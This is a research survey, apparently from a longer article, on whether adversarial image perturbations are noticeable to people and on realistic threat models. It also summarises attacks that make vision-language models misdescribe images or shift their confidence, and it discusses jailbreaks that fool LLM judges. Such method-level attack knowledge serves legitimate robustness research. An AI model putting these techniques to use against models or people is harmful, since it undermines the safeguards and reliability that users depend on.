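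If the 3-norm roughly predicts what people notice, an attacker with a fixed L1 budget can make a change less noticeable by spreading it out. Spreading it evenly over eight times as many values cuts the 3-norm to a quarter. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, limiting each value's change to 32/255 or less preserved a median of 97% of the attacks' success against ordinary classifiers and reduced the median size of the largest change by 80%. In some ImageNet comparisons, the more spread-out changes also had a lower LPIPS distance.

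### SSIM, transport distance and network features

None of the three alternatives that Sen and colleagues tested gave consistent scores to just-noticeable changes. On the panda image, SSIM gave clearly different scores to the loss of contrast and the gradient sign pattern at the points where people began to notice them. On the cat image, the earth mover's distance was far larger for the loss of contrast than for a small box. But they used a one-dimensional formula for this distance, which can't measure how far brightness moves across a picture. We can therefore infer little from this result about the transport distance that Wong and colleagues used in their attacks.

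The network features were the 2,048 numbers in the last hidden layer of Inception V3. For the macaw image, the median feature distance from the original was 1.8 for just-noticeable red dots and 13.6 for a just-noticeable PGD attack. But the PGD attack was designed to change Inception V3's answer, which it can do only by changing these numbers. A network the attack did not target might have given more consistent distances.

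The features in this experiment come from the last hidden layer, which only summarises the whole picture to name the object. LPIPS draws on several layers, so the experiment did not test it. The result is evidence against one way of using a network to measure distance.

### How often people call two pictures different

Laidlaw and colleagues tested LPIPS with the same procedure that its inventors had used for distorted patches. Participants saw a photograph from ImageNet-100 and an attacked version of it, each for one second, with a blank screen for a quarter of a second in between. They then said whether the two pictures were the same.

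The researchers used seven types of attack, each at three budgets and each against a classifier trained against that type. They collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. They also included pairs of identical pictures, which people called different 4.1% of the time. The table gives the share of attacked pairs that people called different. The L∞ budgets are for pixel values from 0 to 255, and the L2 budgets are for pixel values from 0 to 1.

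| Attack (small, medium and large budget) | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ (2, 4, 8) | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| L2 (2.4, 4.7, 9.4) | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| JPEG data | 6% | 16% | 51% |
| stAdv, which moves pixels | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| ReColorAdv, which maps colours | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| Perceptual PGD (LPIPS of 0.25, 0.5, 1) | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| Lagrangian attack (LPIPS of 0.25, 0.5, 1) | 14% | 27% | 45% |

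Laidlaw and colleagues then compared these shares with the average LPIPS distance of each attack's images. The correlation was 0.94 when the activations came from AlexNet, and a little lower with ResNet-50. Even LPIPS distance from an untrained network correlated with people's answers better than L2 distance did.

This is good evidence that LPIPS can put different kinds of small change on a common scale. But the correlation is between averages, so it doesn't show whether LPIPS can predict which of two images from the same attack is easier to notice. Part of the correlation also comes from the study's design, because each attack appears at three budgets, and both people's answers and any sensible measure rise with the budget.

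A measure can correlate highly with human judgments and still make sizeable errors. At an LPIPS budget of 0.5, people called 9% of the perceptual PGD images different but 27% of the Lagrangian attack's images. The budget is only an upper limit, so the PGD images may have used less of it, but a budget of 0.5 allows both. The 27% also matters for perceptual adversarial training, which is usually tested at this budget. Most people missed the Lagrangian attack's changes in a brief comparison, but they called these pairs different more than six times as often as identical ones, so the budget allows many changes that people can see.

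The study also allows a fairer comparison of attacks, because it shows how strong each one is when people notice it about equally often. L∞ changes of 4/255 fooled the classifier trained against them 44% of the time, and people noticed 11% of the changes. L2 changes fooled their classifier 59% of the time, and people noticed 12%. The Lagrangian attack at its smallest budget fooled its classifier 77% of the time, and people noticed 14%. The budgets labelled medium are less comparable, since people noticed ReColorAdv nearly four times as often as the L∞ attack.

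### Rating pictures one at a time

An unrestricted attack aims to produce an image that looks natural to someone who hasn't seen the original, so a test of it should show people the image without the original. Fazlija and colleagues asked 346 people to rate single pictures from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Each person rated 50 unaltered ImageNet photographs and 50 images from one attack, drawn at random and mixed together, along with six attention checks.

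Participants had to pass a colour blindness test, because many of the attacks change colours. They also read an explanation of common edits, such as filters, recolouring and sharpened edges, and had to pick out the edited picture in at least five of six pairs. They were therefore alert to tampering and probably better at spotting it than someone who comes across an image online.

The usual statistical test is used to detect a difference between two averages. If it finds no significant difference, that doesn't show the averages are equal, because the study may have been too small to detect one. Fazlija and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test, which starts from the assumption that the average ratings for real and attacked images differ by more than a chosen margin. An attack passes only if the ratings are close enough for this assumption to be rejected in both directions.

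They set the margin at 0.2 points. To choose it, they repeatedly drew random groups of 50 participants from the three studies of colour attacks and calculated each group's average rating of real photographs. In the most variable study, the averages stayed within about 0.2 of the overall average, so a difference of that size could come from the choice of raters alone.

No attack came close to passing. The table gives the share of photographs on which each attack fooled the classifier, and the average ratings.

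| Attack | Success rate | Real photographs | Attacked images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue shift | 14% | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 31% | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92% | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 45% | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 8% | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 43% | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.87 |

The smallest difference is more than five times the margin. A revised version of the paper adds a seventh attack, designed to fool classifiers it has no access to. This attack fooled the classifier on only 3.6% of the photographs, and its images averaged −0.52, compared with 0.49 for real ones.

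Participants who saw AdvPP or ACA images rated real photographs lower and took longer than the others, averaging about 23 minutes rather than 18 or 19. Subtler edits seem to make people doubt real photographs too, so a rating depends partly on what else the person has seen. The difference between the average ratings of real and attacked images is therefore a better guide than the rating of attacked images alone. By that measure, ACA did slightly better than the much simpler hue shift, even though its images were rated lower.

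### Did the classifier force larger edits?

The attacks targeted a ResNet-50 trained against L∞ changes of 4/255. Fazlija and colleagues chose it because it resists small pixel changes, so an attack has to make a more substantial edit to fool it. They also used only photographs that it classified correctly with high confidence. Both choices make the attacker's task harder than in most of the papers that introduced these attacks, so the edits are probably larger.

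The results for cAdv, an attack that recolours pictures with a neural network, suggest how much the choice of classifier might matter. When Bhattad and colleagues used it on an ordinary ResNet-50, people who briefly compared the altered pictures with the originals found them nearly as realistic. In the later study, cAdv images averaged −1.67, where −2 was the lowest possible score. The time limit and the question also differed between the studies, so the classifier isn't the only possible reason. Fazlija and colleagues note that the distinctive patches of colour were less pronounced in the original paper's sample images, which they say could reflect either the robust classifier or a careful choice of samples.

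To check whether their finding depends on this one classifier, they also showed the same attacked images to four ordinary classifiers and counted how many each image fooled. This count had almost no relation to how people thought the image looked, with rank correlations between −0.16 and 0.08. (A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the images in the same order, and 0 if their orders are unrelated.) But all these images had been made to fool the robust classifier. Finding out whether subtler edits could fool an ordinary classifier would require attacking one directly and collecting new ratings.

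### Fifteen metrics against the ratings

Fazlija and colleagues scored every attacked image with 15 metrics that compare it with its original, including LPIPS, SSIM and several newer learned ones. For each attack, they calculated the rank correlation between each metric and the average human rating. The best metric overall was TOPIQ, a learned measure of image quality. The second column of the table shows the average number of ratings per rated image for each attack.

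| Attack | Ratings per image | TOPIQ | Best metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hue shift | 8.8 | 0.46 | TOPIQ |
| cAdv | 3.4 | −0.06 | PieAPP, 0.17 |
| Natural Color Fool | 1.7 | 0.13 | PSNR, 0.15 |
| DiffAttack | 2.2 | 0.27 | TOPIQ |
| AdvPP | 10.4 | 0.10 | TOPIQ |
| ACA | 2.3 | 0.14 | TOPIQ |

PSNR is a rescaled mean squared error, so it gives the same ranking as L2 distance for images of the same size. So for Natural Color Fool, a form of pixel distance did better than LPIPS and every other learned metric, although the correlation was very weak.

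Some of these correlations are low partly because the ratings are noisy. With only one or two ratings per image, even a perfect metric would correlate poorly with the average. Most images from Natural Color Fool and cAdv also got ratings near the bottom of the scale, which leaves little variation to predict. Neither explanation works well for AdvPP, because its images had about ten ratings each and averaged well above the bottom of the scale. Yet the best metric reached a correlation of only 0.10, which is probably the clearest evidence that current metrics don't capture what people respond to in such images.

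Automated scores for whole collections of images were even more misleading. Fazlija and colleagues combined eight scores, most of which measure how closely a set of attacked images resembles a set of real ones. Natural Color Fool ranked first of six attacks, though people found it the most obvious. AdvPP, which people found the least obvious, ranked fifth. One of the eight scores, the Fréchet distance, was 147 for Natural Color Fool and 1,865 for AdvPP. That gap may partly reflect the number of images, because the distance tends to be larger for small collections and there were about 240 images from AdvPP, compared with about 2,700 from Natural Color Fool.

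A full human study of one attack costs about £215, so the researchers also gave the same rating scale to GPT-4o, a 2024 language model that accepts images, for at most $4.90 per attack. It rated about 90% or more of the images from four of the attacks negatively, but only 61% of those from ACA and 29% of those from AdvPP. It could therefore save the cost of a human study when an attack is obvious, but it was least reliable on the subtlest of the six attacks.

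### Why the studies disagree

The three experiments gave people different access to the original. Sen and colleagues let participants switch between the original and the altered picture for as long as they liked. Laidlaw and colleagues showed participants each picture once, with a blank screen in between to hide any flicker. Fazlija and colleagues had participants judge each picture without its original.

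This probably explains much of the difference in people's apparent sensitivity. Half the participants noticed the gradient sign pattern on the panda once it reached about 4 steps per value, and the PGD pattern on the macaw once its average (root-mean-square) change reached about 2 steps. In the brief comparison, people called only 11% of pairs different at an L∞ budget of 4. But Redgrave and Czajka's participants, who had practised on examples, noticed most changes of this size without a direct comparison, so practice can apparently make up for not having one. The attacks also targeted different classifiers, which may have made some patterns easier to see than others.

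The statistical questions also differ. Sen and colleagues held noticeability constant and tested whether a measure stayed constant too, while Laidlaw and colleagues let noticeability vary from 6% to 75% and tested whether the measure rose with it. A measure can easily pass the second test and fail the first. For example, if LPIPS gave one kind of just-noticeable change twice the distance of another, it would fail the first test but could still correlate strongly with people's answers over a wide range of budgets.

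Fazlija and colleagues tested the metrics on the hardest statistical task, ranking images within a single attack. But averaging over each attack, as Laidlaw and colleagues did, would not have made the metrics perform well. Ranking the six attacks by average TOPIQ score and by average human rating gives a rank correlation of about 0.37. This figure is very uncertain with only six attacks, but it is far below 0.94.

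More importantly, LPIPS, SSIM and TOPIQ measure how much an image differs from its original, while the raters judged whether it looked like an unedited photograph. An image can change a lot and still look unedited. ACA, for example, often produces pictures that only loosely resemble the original. Its images had the lowest average TOPIQ score of the six attacks, but people rated them as more real than those of three others.

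A metric that compares an image with its original can therefore predict whether the two are indistinguishable, but not whether the new image is inconspicuous. The low correlations in Fazlija and colleagues' study are weak evidence against using LPIPS to limit small changes. The strong correlation in Laidlaw and colleagues' study does not support papers that cite a low LPIPS distance as evidence that a large recolouring looks natural.

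### Budgets of 8/255 and 16/255

Attacks on vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, still rely on L∞ budgets that these experiments call into question. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) uses a budget of 8/255 for an attack that leaves a model's answer unchanged but lowers its confidence when the answer is right and raises it when the answer is wrong. People noticed 39% of L∞ changes of this size in Laidlaw and colleagues' brief comparison, and far more in Redgrave and Czajka's study.

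*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an L∞ budget of 16/255. Its attack makes a commercial model describe a picture as if it showed something else, and it succeeded 60% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 97% against Claude Sonnet 5.5. The average change was about 10 steps per value, more than the largest L∞ budget in Laidlaw and colleagues' study allows for any single value. People comparing the altered picture with the original would probably notice most such changes.

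In a small study in the same paper, human viewers found the attack's images about as good as its predecessor's and better than those of other attacks. The study only compared attacks with each other, so even the best one's changes could still be visible. A smaller budget would make the changes harder to see, but at 4/255 every attack in the comparison was weak against GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol.

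## When does an attack need to go unnoticed at all?

A noticeable attack can still succeed if nobody is looking or if the people who see it don't mind. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Justin Gilmer and four co-authors looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to produce inputs that people can't distinguish from a given original. They found no compelling example. Attackers often benefit from subtlety, because it can delay discovery or make the attack easier to deny. But if a subtle change doesn't work, they can usually make a larger one or start from a different input.

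Gilmer and colleagues classify attackers by what they are free to submit. The table gives an example of each kind.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A change that people can't distinguish from a given original | None found |
| Any change to a given input that preserves its content | A pirated boxing match that has to get past a copyright filter |
| Any input that doesn't look suspicious | A banned visitor's disguise, where the guards don't know the visitor's face |
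| Any input that carries certain content | Spam email |
| Any input at all | A face held up to a stolen phone |

The people watching the pirated match want the pirate to succeed, so they will tolerate cropping or a thick border. Yet well over fifty papers on defences give the attacker a random test image and a small Lp budget, a setting closest to the first row.

### A guard at the door and a stolen phone

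Suppose a guard stands next to a face recognition system that admits only people on an approved list. Researchers have fooled such systems with specially made glasses. But the systems make mistakes, so the guard may have instructions to compare each visitor with the photograph the system matched. Gilmer and colleagues argue that an attacker would then prefer a good disguise, which could fool both the guard and the system.

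The guard compares the attacker's face with a photograph of the person the attacker is impersonating, so visual similarity matters. An Lp limit, however, would measure change from the attacker's undisguised face, which the guard never sees. A full disguise could therefore far exceed any usual limit and still work, while glasses that change few pixels could fail as soon as the guard looks at the photograph.

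When a thief tries to get past the face recognition lock on a stolen phone, nobody inspects the input, so the thief can show the phone anything they can physically make. The phone's designers can respond without improving the classifier, for example by adding a depth sensor.

Borji makes a similar point about systems that process millions of images. A company would gain little from automating face checks if a person still checked every face, so the usual reason for requiring imperceptible changes, that someone would notice and report a visible one, may not apply. This argument is weaker where people review some of the inputs later. Gilmer and colleagues mention traffic cameras, where a driver can challenge a ticket and someone then looks at the photograph.

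The most common example in the defence papers was a stop sign with tiny changes that would make a self-driving car misread it. Anyone who wants the car to miss the sign could more easily knock it over. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because wind also blows signs down.

### Attacks that ignore the distance limit

An attacker may not need to change an image at all. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary pictures until the model gets one wrong. The top CIFAR-10 model in the RobustBench paper misclassifies 7.8% of unaltered test images, so it has about a 55% chance of getting at least one of ten random images wrong. Many defences raise this error rate and so make this attack easier.

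Large changes that fool a model can also be easy to find. Gilmer and colleagues reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model to 0% by changing only the background, leaving alone every pixel within two steps of the digit's bright strokes. They also fooled the model by drawing a line across each digit at a random angle, which took a median of six tries. They suggest training on some kinds of content-preserving change and testing on others, as Kang and colleagues later did in their benchmark of unforeseen attacks.

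One of the five authors, Ian Goodfellow, disagreed with part of this argument, and the paper includes the dissent. Goodfellow thinks researchers should test a model on the mixture of inputs it will really face, which will usually include some attacks but not consist entirely of them. Suppose a defence lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs by c and raises it on attacked inputs by g. If all errors are equally costly, the defence is worthwhile when the share of inputs that come from attackers is greater than

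c / (c + g).

A defence that loses 5 points on ordinary inputs and gains 45 on attacked ones is worthwhile if attackers send more than 10% of the inputs. For one published defence against L∞ attacks, the threshold was 7.1%. Another was not the best choice at any share of attacked inputs.

### A contest with human judges

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposes a contest with no distance limit. Defenders submit a model that labels an image "bird" or "bicycle", or abstains. Attackers can study the model's code and parameters, then submit any image they like instead of a slightly modified test image (Google Research, *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*). An attack succeeds if every human judge agrees that the image clearly shows one of the two, and the model confidently gives the other answer.

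The task is deliberately easy. People can reliably tell a bird from a bicycle, and existing models could already do so perfectly on ordinary test images. The main rules were:

- A model may abstain on at most 20% of a private set of ordinary pictures, so it can't win by never answering.
- A single confident mistake breaks a defence.
- The first defence to survive for 90 days wins half the prize money. The other half goes to attackers.
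- The organisers publish each week's attacks, and every new defence has to withstand all the earlier ones.

Unanimous labels avoid both problems with a distance limit. A tilted bicycle is a fair test however many pixels have changed, and a bicycle redrawn as a bird counts as a bird. But people have to look at every attack. The organisers planned to accept no more than ten a day from each team, whereas adversarial training needs a new attack on every image in every round. Defences also only pass or fail the contest, so the results can't show whether one broken defence is slightly better than another. And because a model may abstain on every attacked image, winning would have shown that a model avoids confident mistakes, but not that it can recognise a tilted bicycle.

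Brown and colleagues planned a warm-up with three fixed attacks, two that change pixel values and one that rotates and shifts the image. They expected many defences to do well by fitting these attacks without resisting others, and they gave this as one reason for the open contest.

A later competition also used human judges. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) describes an automatic score that multiplied an attack's success rate by a measure of naturalness and a measure of similarity based on LPIPS. An LPIPS distance of 0.2 or less earned full marks for similarity, and 0.7 or more earned none. The judges decided the final ranking by assessing whether each change had altered what the picture showed and rating the picture's quality from 1 to 5.

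The winner among 1,559 teams used a method built on the fast gradient sign method, according to *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (2022). So a pixel attack came first even without an Lp limit. This is less surprising because the judges rewarded image quality, which favours small changes.

Brown and colleagues' contest didn't require images to look unedited. Fazlija and colleagues later defined unrestricted adversarial examples as having to look unedited, so a clearly edited picture that would win the contest might not count as one.

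### The case for the Lp ball

Researchers can defend the Lp ball without claiming that real attackers stay inside it. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the inventors of the fast gradient sign method meant the Lp ball as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate without human judges, and hoped that its solution would carry over to harder problems.

Rando and colleagues compare image attacks with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model past its safeguards, to show how much harder research becomes without such a limit. The right label for a picture depends on what it shows. If someone replaces a cat with a dog, the classifier is right to answer "dog", so researchers need a rule to ensure that the altered picture still shows a cat. A language model, by contrast, should never give certain harmful answers, whatever the prompt. A jailbreak therefore doesn't have to stay close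 to an original prompt, and any prompt could be an attack.

Jailbreak results are hard to compare. Researchers have no formal definition of a harmful answer, so they often use another language model as the judge, and an attack may fool the judge too. People still find stronger jailbreaks than automated searches do. With image classifiers, automated attacks outperformed people because the goal was precise and the attacks could use the gradient to reach it.

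Resisting changes within the ball is also a minimum standard, because a model that fails on tiny, label-preserving changes isn't robust. Carlini and colleagues add that such failures show a large gap between machines and people, since small changes can make a classifier that normally outperforms people less accurate than even the most uninformed person. They therefore see robustness as a measure of progress separate from ordinary accuracy.

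Finally, a mathematical guarantee needs a defined set, and a program can't check "every image that people would still call a bird." But the range of angles in a certificate for rotations is just as precise as an Lp ball.

### Did the problem absorb too much effort?

According to Gilmer and colleagues, solutions have mostly not carried over as hoped. The best defences trained directly against the chosen norm and did not generalise to other threat models, though Kang and colleagues later found that L∞ training with a small budget helps somewhat against unforeseen attacks. By 2018, researchers had also broken 18 defences that had seemed successful when first tested.

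Borji calls the setting "somewhat contrived" and thinks it has kept researchers working on the wrong kinds of model. *Ares* (2022) argues that people who build machine-learning systems don't take these attacks seriously partly because of the usual threat model and a lack of tools for studying how attackers and defenders respond to each other. It cites a survey in which most organisations had heard of adversarial examples but had no tools to deal with them.

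Rando and colleagues are also disappointed with the field's slow progress. In the workshop version of their paper, *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), they add that the vast majority of research stayed on this narrow problem and that unrestricted attacks got much less attention. They still don't conclude that researchers should give up on narrow problems, because they see little hope of solving the vaguer problems that language models raise if researchers can't solve a precise one. They also present the opposing view, that the field looks less orderly because researchers have finally turned from toy problems to real threats.

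The two camps overlap. Goodfellow co-wrote the paper that introduced the fast gradient sign method, the critique by Gilmer and colleagues, and the contest proposal. Carlini helped write a guide to testing defences, the contest proposal and the paper with Rando. Much of the disagreement is about which claims a result supports. Rando and colleagues accept two reasons for this research, finding real security problems and understanding how models fail, and ask researchers to state in every paper which one applies. An Lp result can help explain how models fail even if no attacker would stay within the limit. A paper that claims to make a product safer needs a threat model based on that product.

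Attacks on vision-language models, such as that of Khanmohammadi and colleagues, still use L∞ budgets of 8/255 or more, probably because such budgets are easy to enforce and make results comparable with earlier ones. Neither advantage is evidence that people won't notice the changes.

### When the picture has to look the same

An artist who alters a painting before posting it online does care how it looks. Glaze is a tool that adds a small change, called a cloak, to digital artwork. Its purpose is to stop people from training an image generator to copy the artist's style. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023), in *Glaze*, describe how it works:

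1. Choose a target style that differs clearly from the artist's own, such as Van Gogh's.
2. Use an image generator to make a version of the artwork in that style, with the same subject and layout.
3. Search for a small change that makes the original artwork's features resemble those of the restyled version.

Here, features are the numbers that a network inside the generator uses to describe a picture. If x is the artwork, δ the cloak, x_T the restyled version and Φ the network, the search minimises

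‖Φ(x_T) − Φ(x + δ)‖² + α · max(LPIPS(x, x + δ) − p, 0).

The first term brings the features closer to the target style. The second penalises the cloak only when its LPIPS distance exceeds the budget p, and α sets how heavily. Because this is a penalty, the program can exceed the budget slightly if that brings the features close enough to the target style. LPIPS also doesn't directly limit how much any single pixel value can change.

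The usual value of p is 0.05. Standard LPIPS is a squared distance, so this corresponds to about 0.22 on the scale that Laidlaw and colleagues used, less than half their usual testing budget of 0.5. The comparison is rough because they also changed the weights.

Shan and colleagues chose the budget by surveying 1,156 artists. They showed them pairs of original and cloaked pictures and asked if they would post the cloaked version on their own website. At a budget of 0.05, more than 92% were willing. Reducing the budget to 0.03 raised this only to 94.3%. At 0.2, where the cloak is clearly visible, about a third were still willing. Many artists already post low-resolution copies or add visible watermarks, so they are used to giving up some quality for protection.

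This is better evidence than exists for most budgets, but it shows which changes artists will accept, which may include changes they can see. Larger cloaks also brought little extra protection in the original tests. Without a cloak, 4.6% of artists judged that an attempt to copy a style had failed, compared with 93.3% with a cloak at a budget of 0.05 and 96.1% at 0.2.

Later tests were much less encouraging. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested Glaze and two similar tools on the work of ten artists. Widely available image-processing tools could remove most of the protection. Online workers often judged imitations based on protected art to be about as good as imitations based on unprotected art. Most of the artists the researchers approached were reluctant to take part, so the study doesn't show whether artists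 would have been stricter judges. The tools also worked much better for some artists than for others, and artists had no way to check how well protected they were.

Glaze's developers released version 2.1 to counter the methods in the study, but it can't protect pictures that someone has already downloaded. Hönig and colleagues see this as a lasting disadvantage for artists, who have to choose their protection first, while a copier can wait for better tools. The need to keep the picture looking the same probably makes this worse, because a copier can remove a barely visible change without spoiling the picture.

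Image quality also matters to someone who wants to remove an invisible watermark, a faint pattern that lets software identify where a picture came from. Heavy blurring might destroy the pattern, but it would also ruin the picture. A test of a watermark therefore has to measure both whether the software still detects it and how good the picture looks. But the picture doesn't have to look identical to the original. A slightly brighter or cropped copy may be just as useful, so judging quality by Lp distance could make a successful removal look like a failure.
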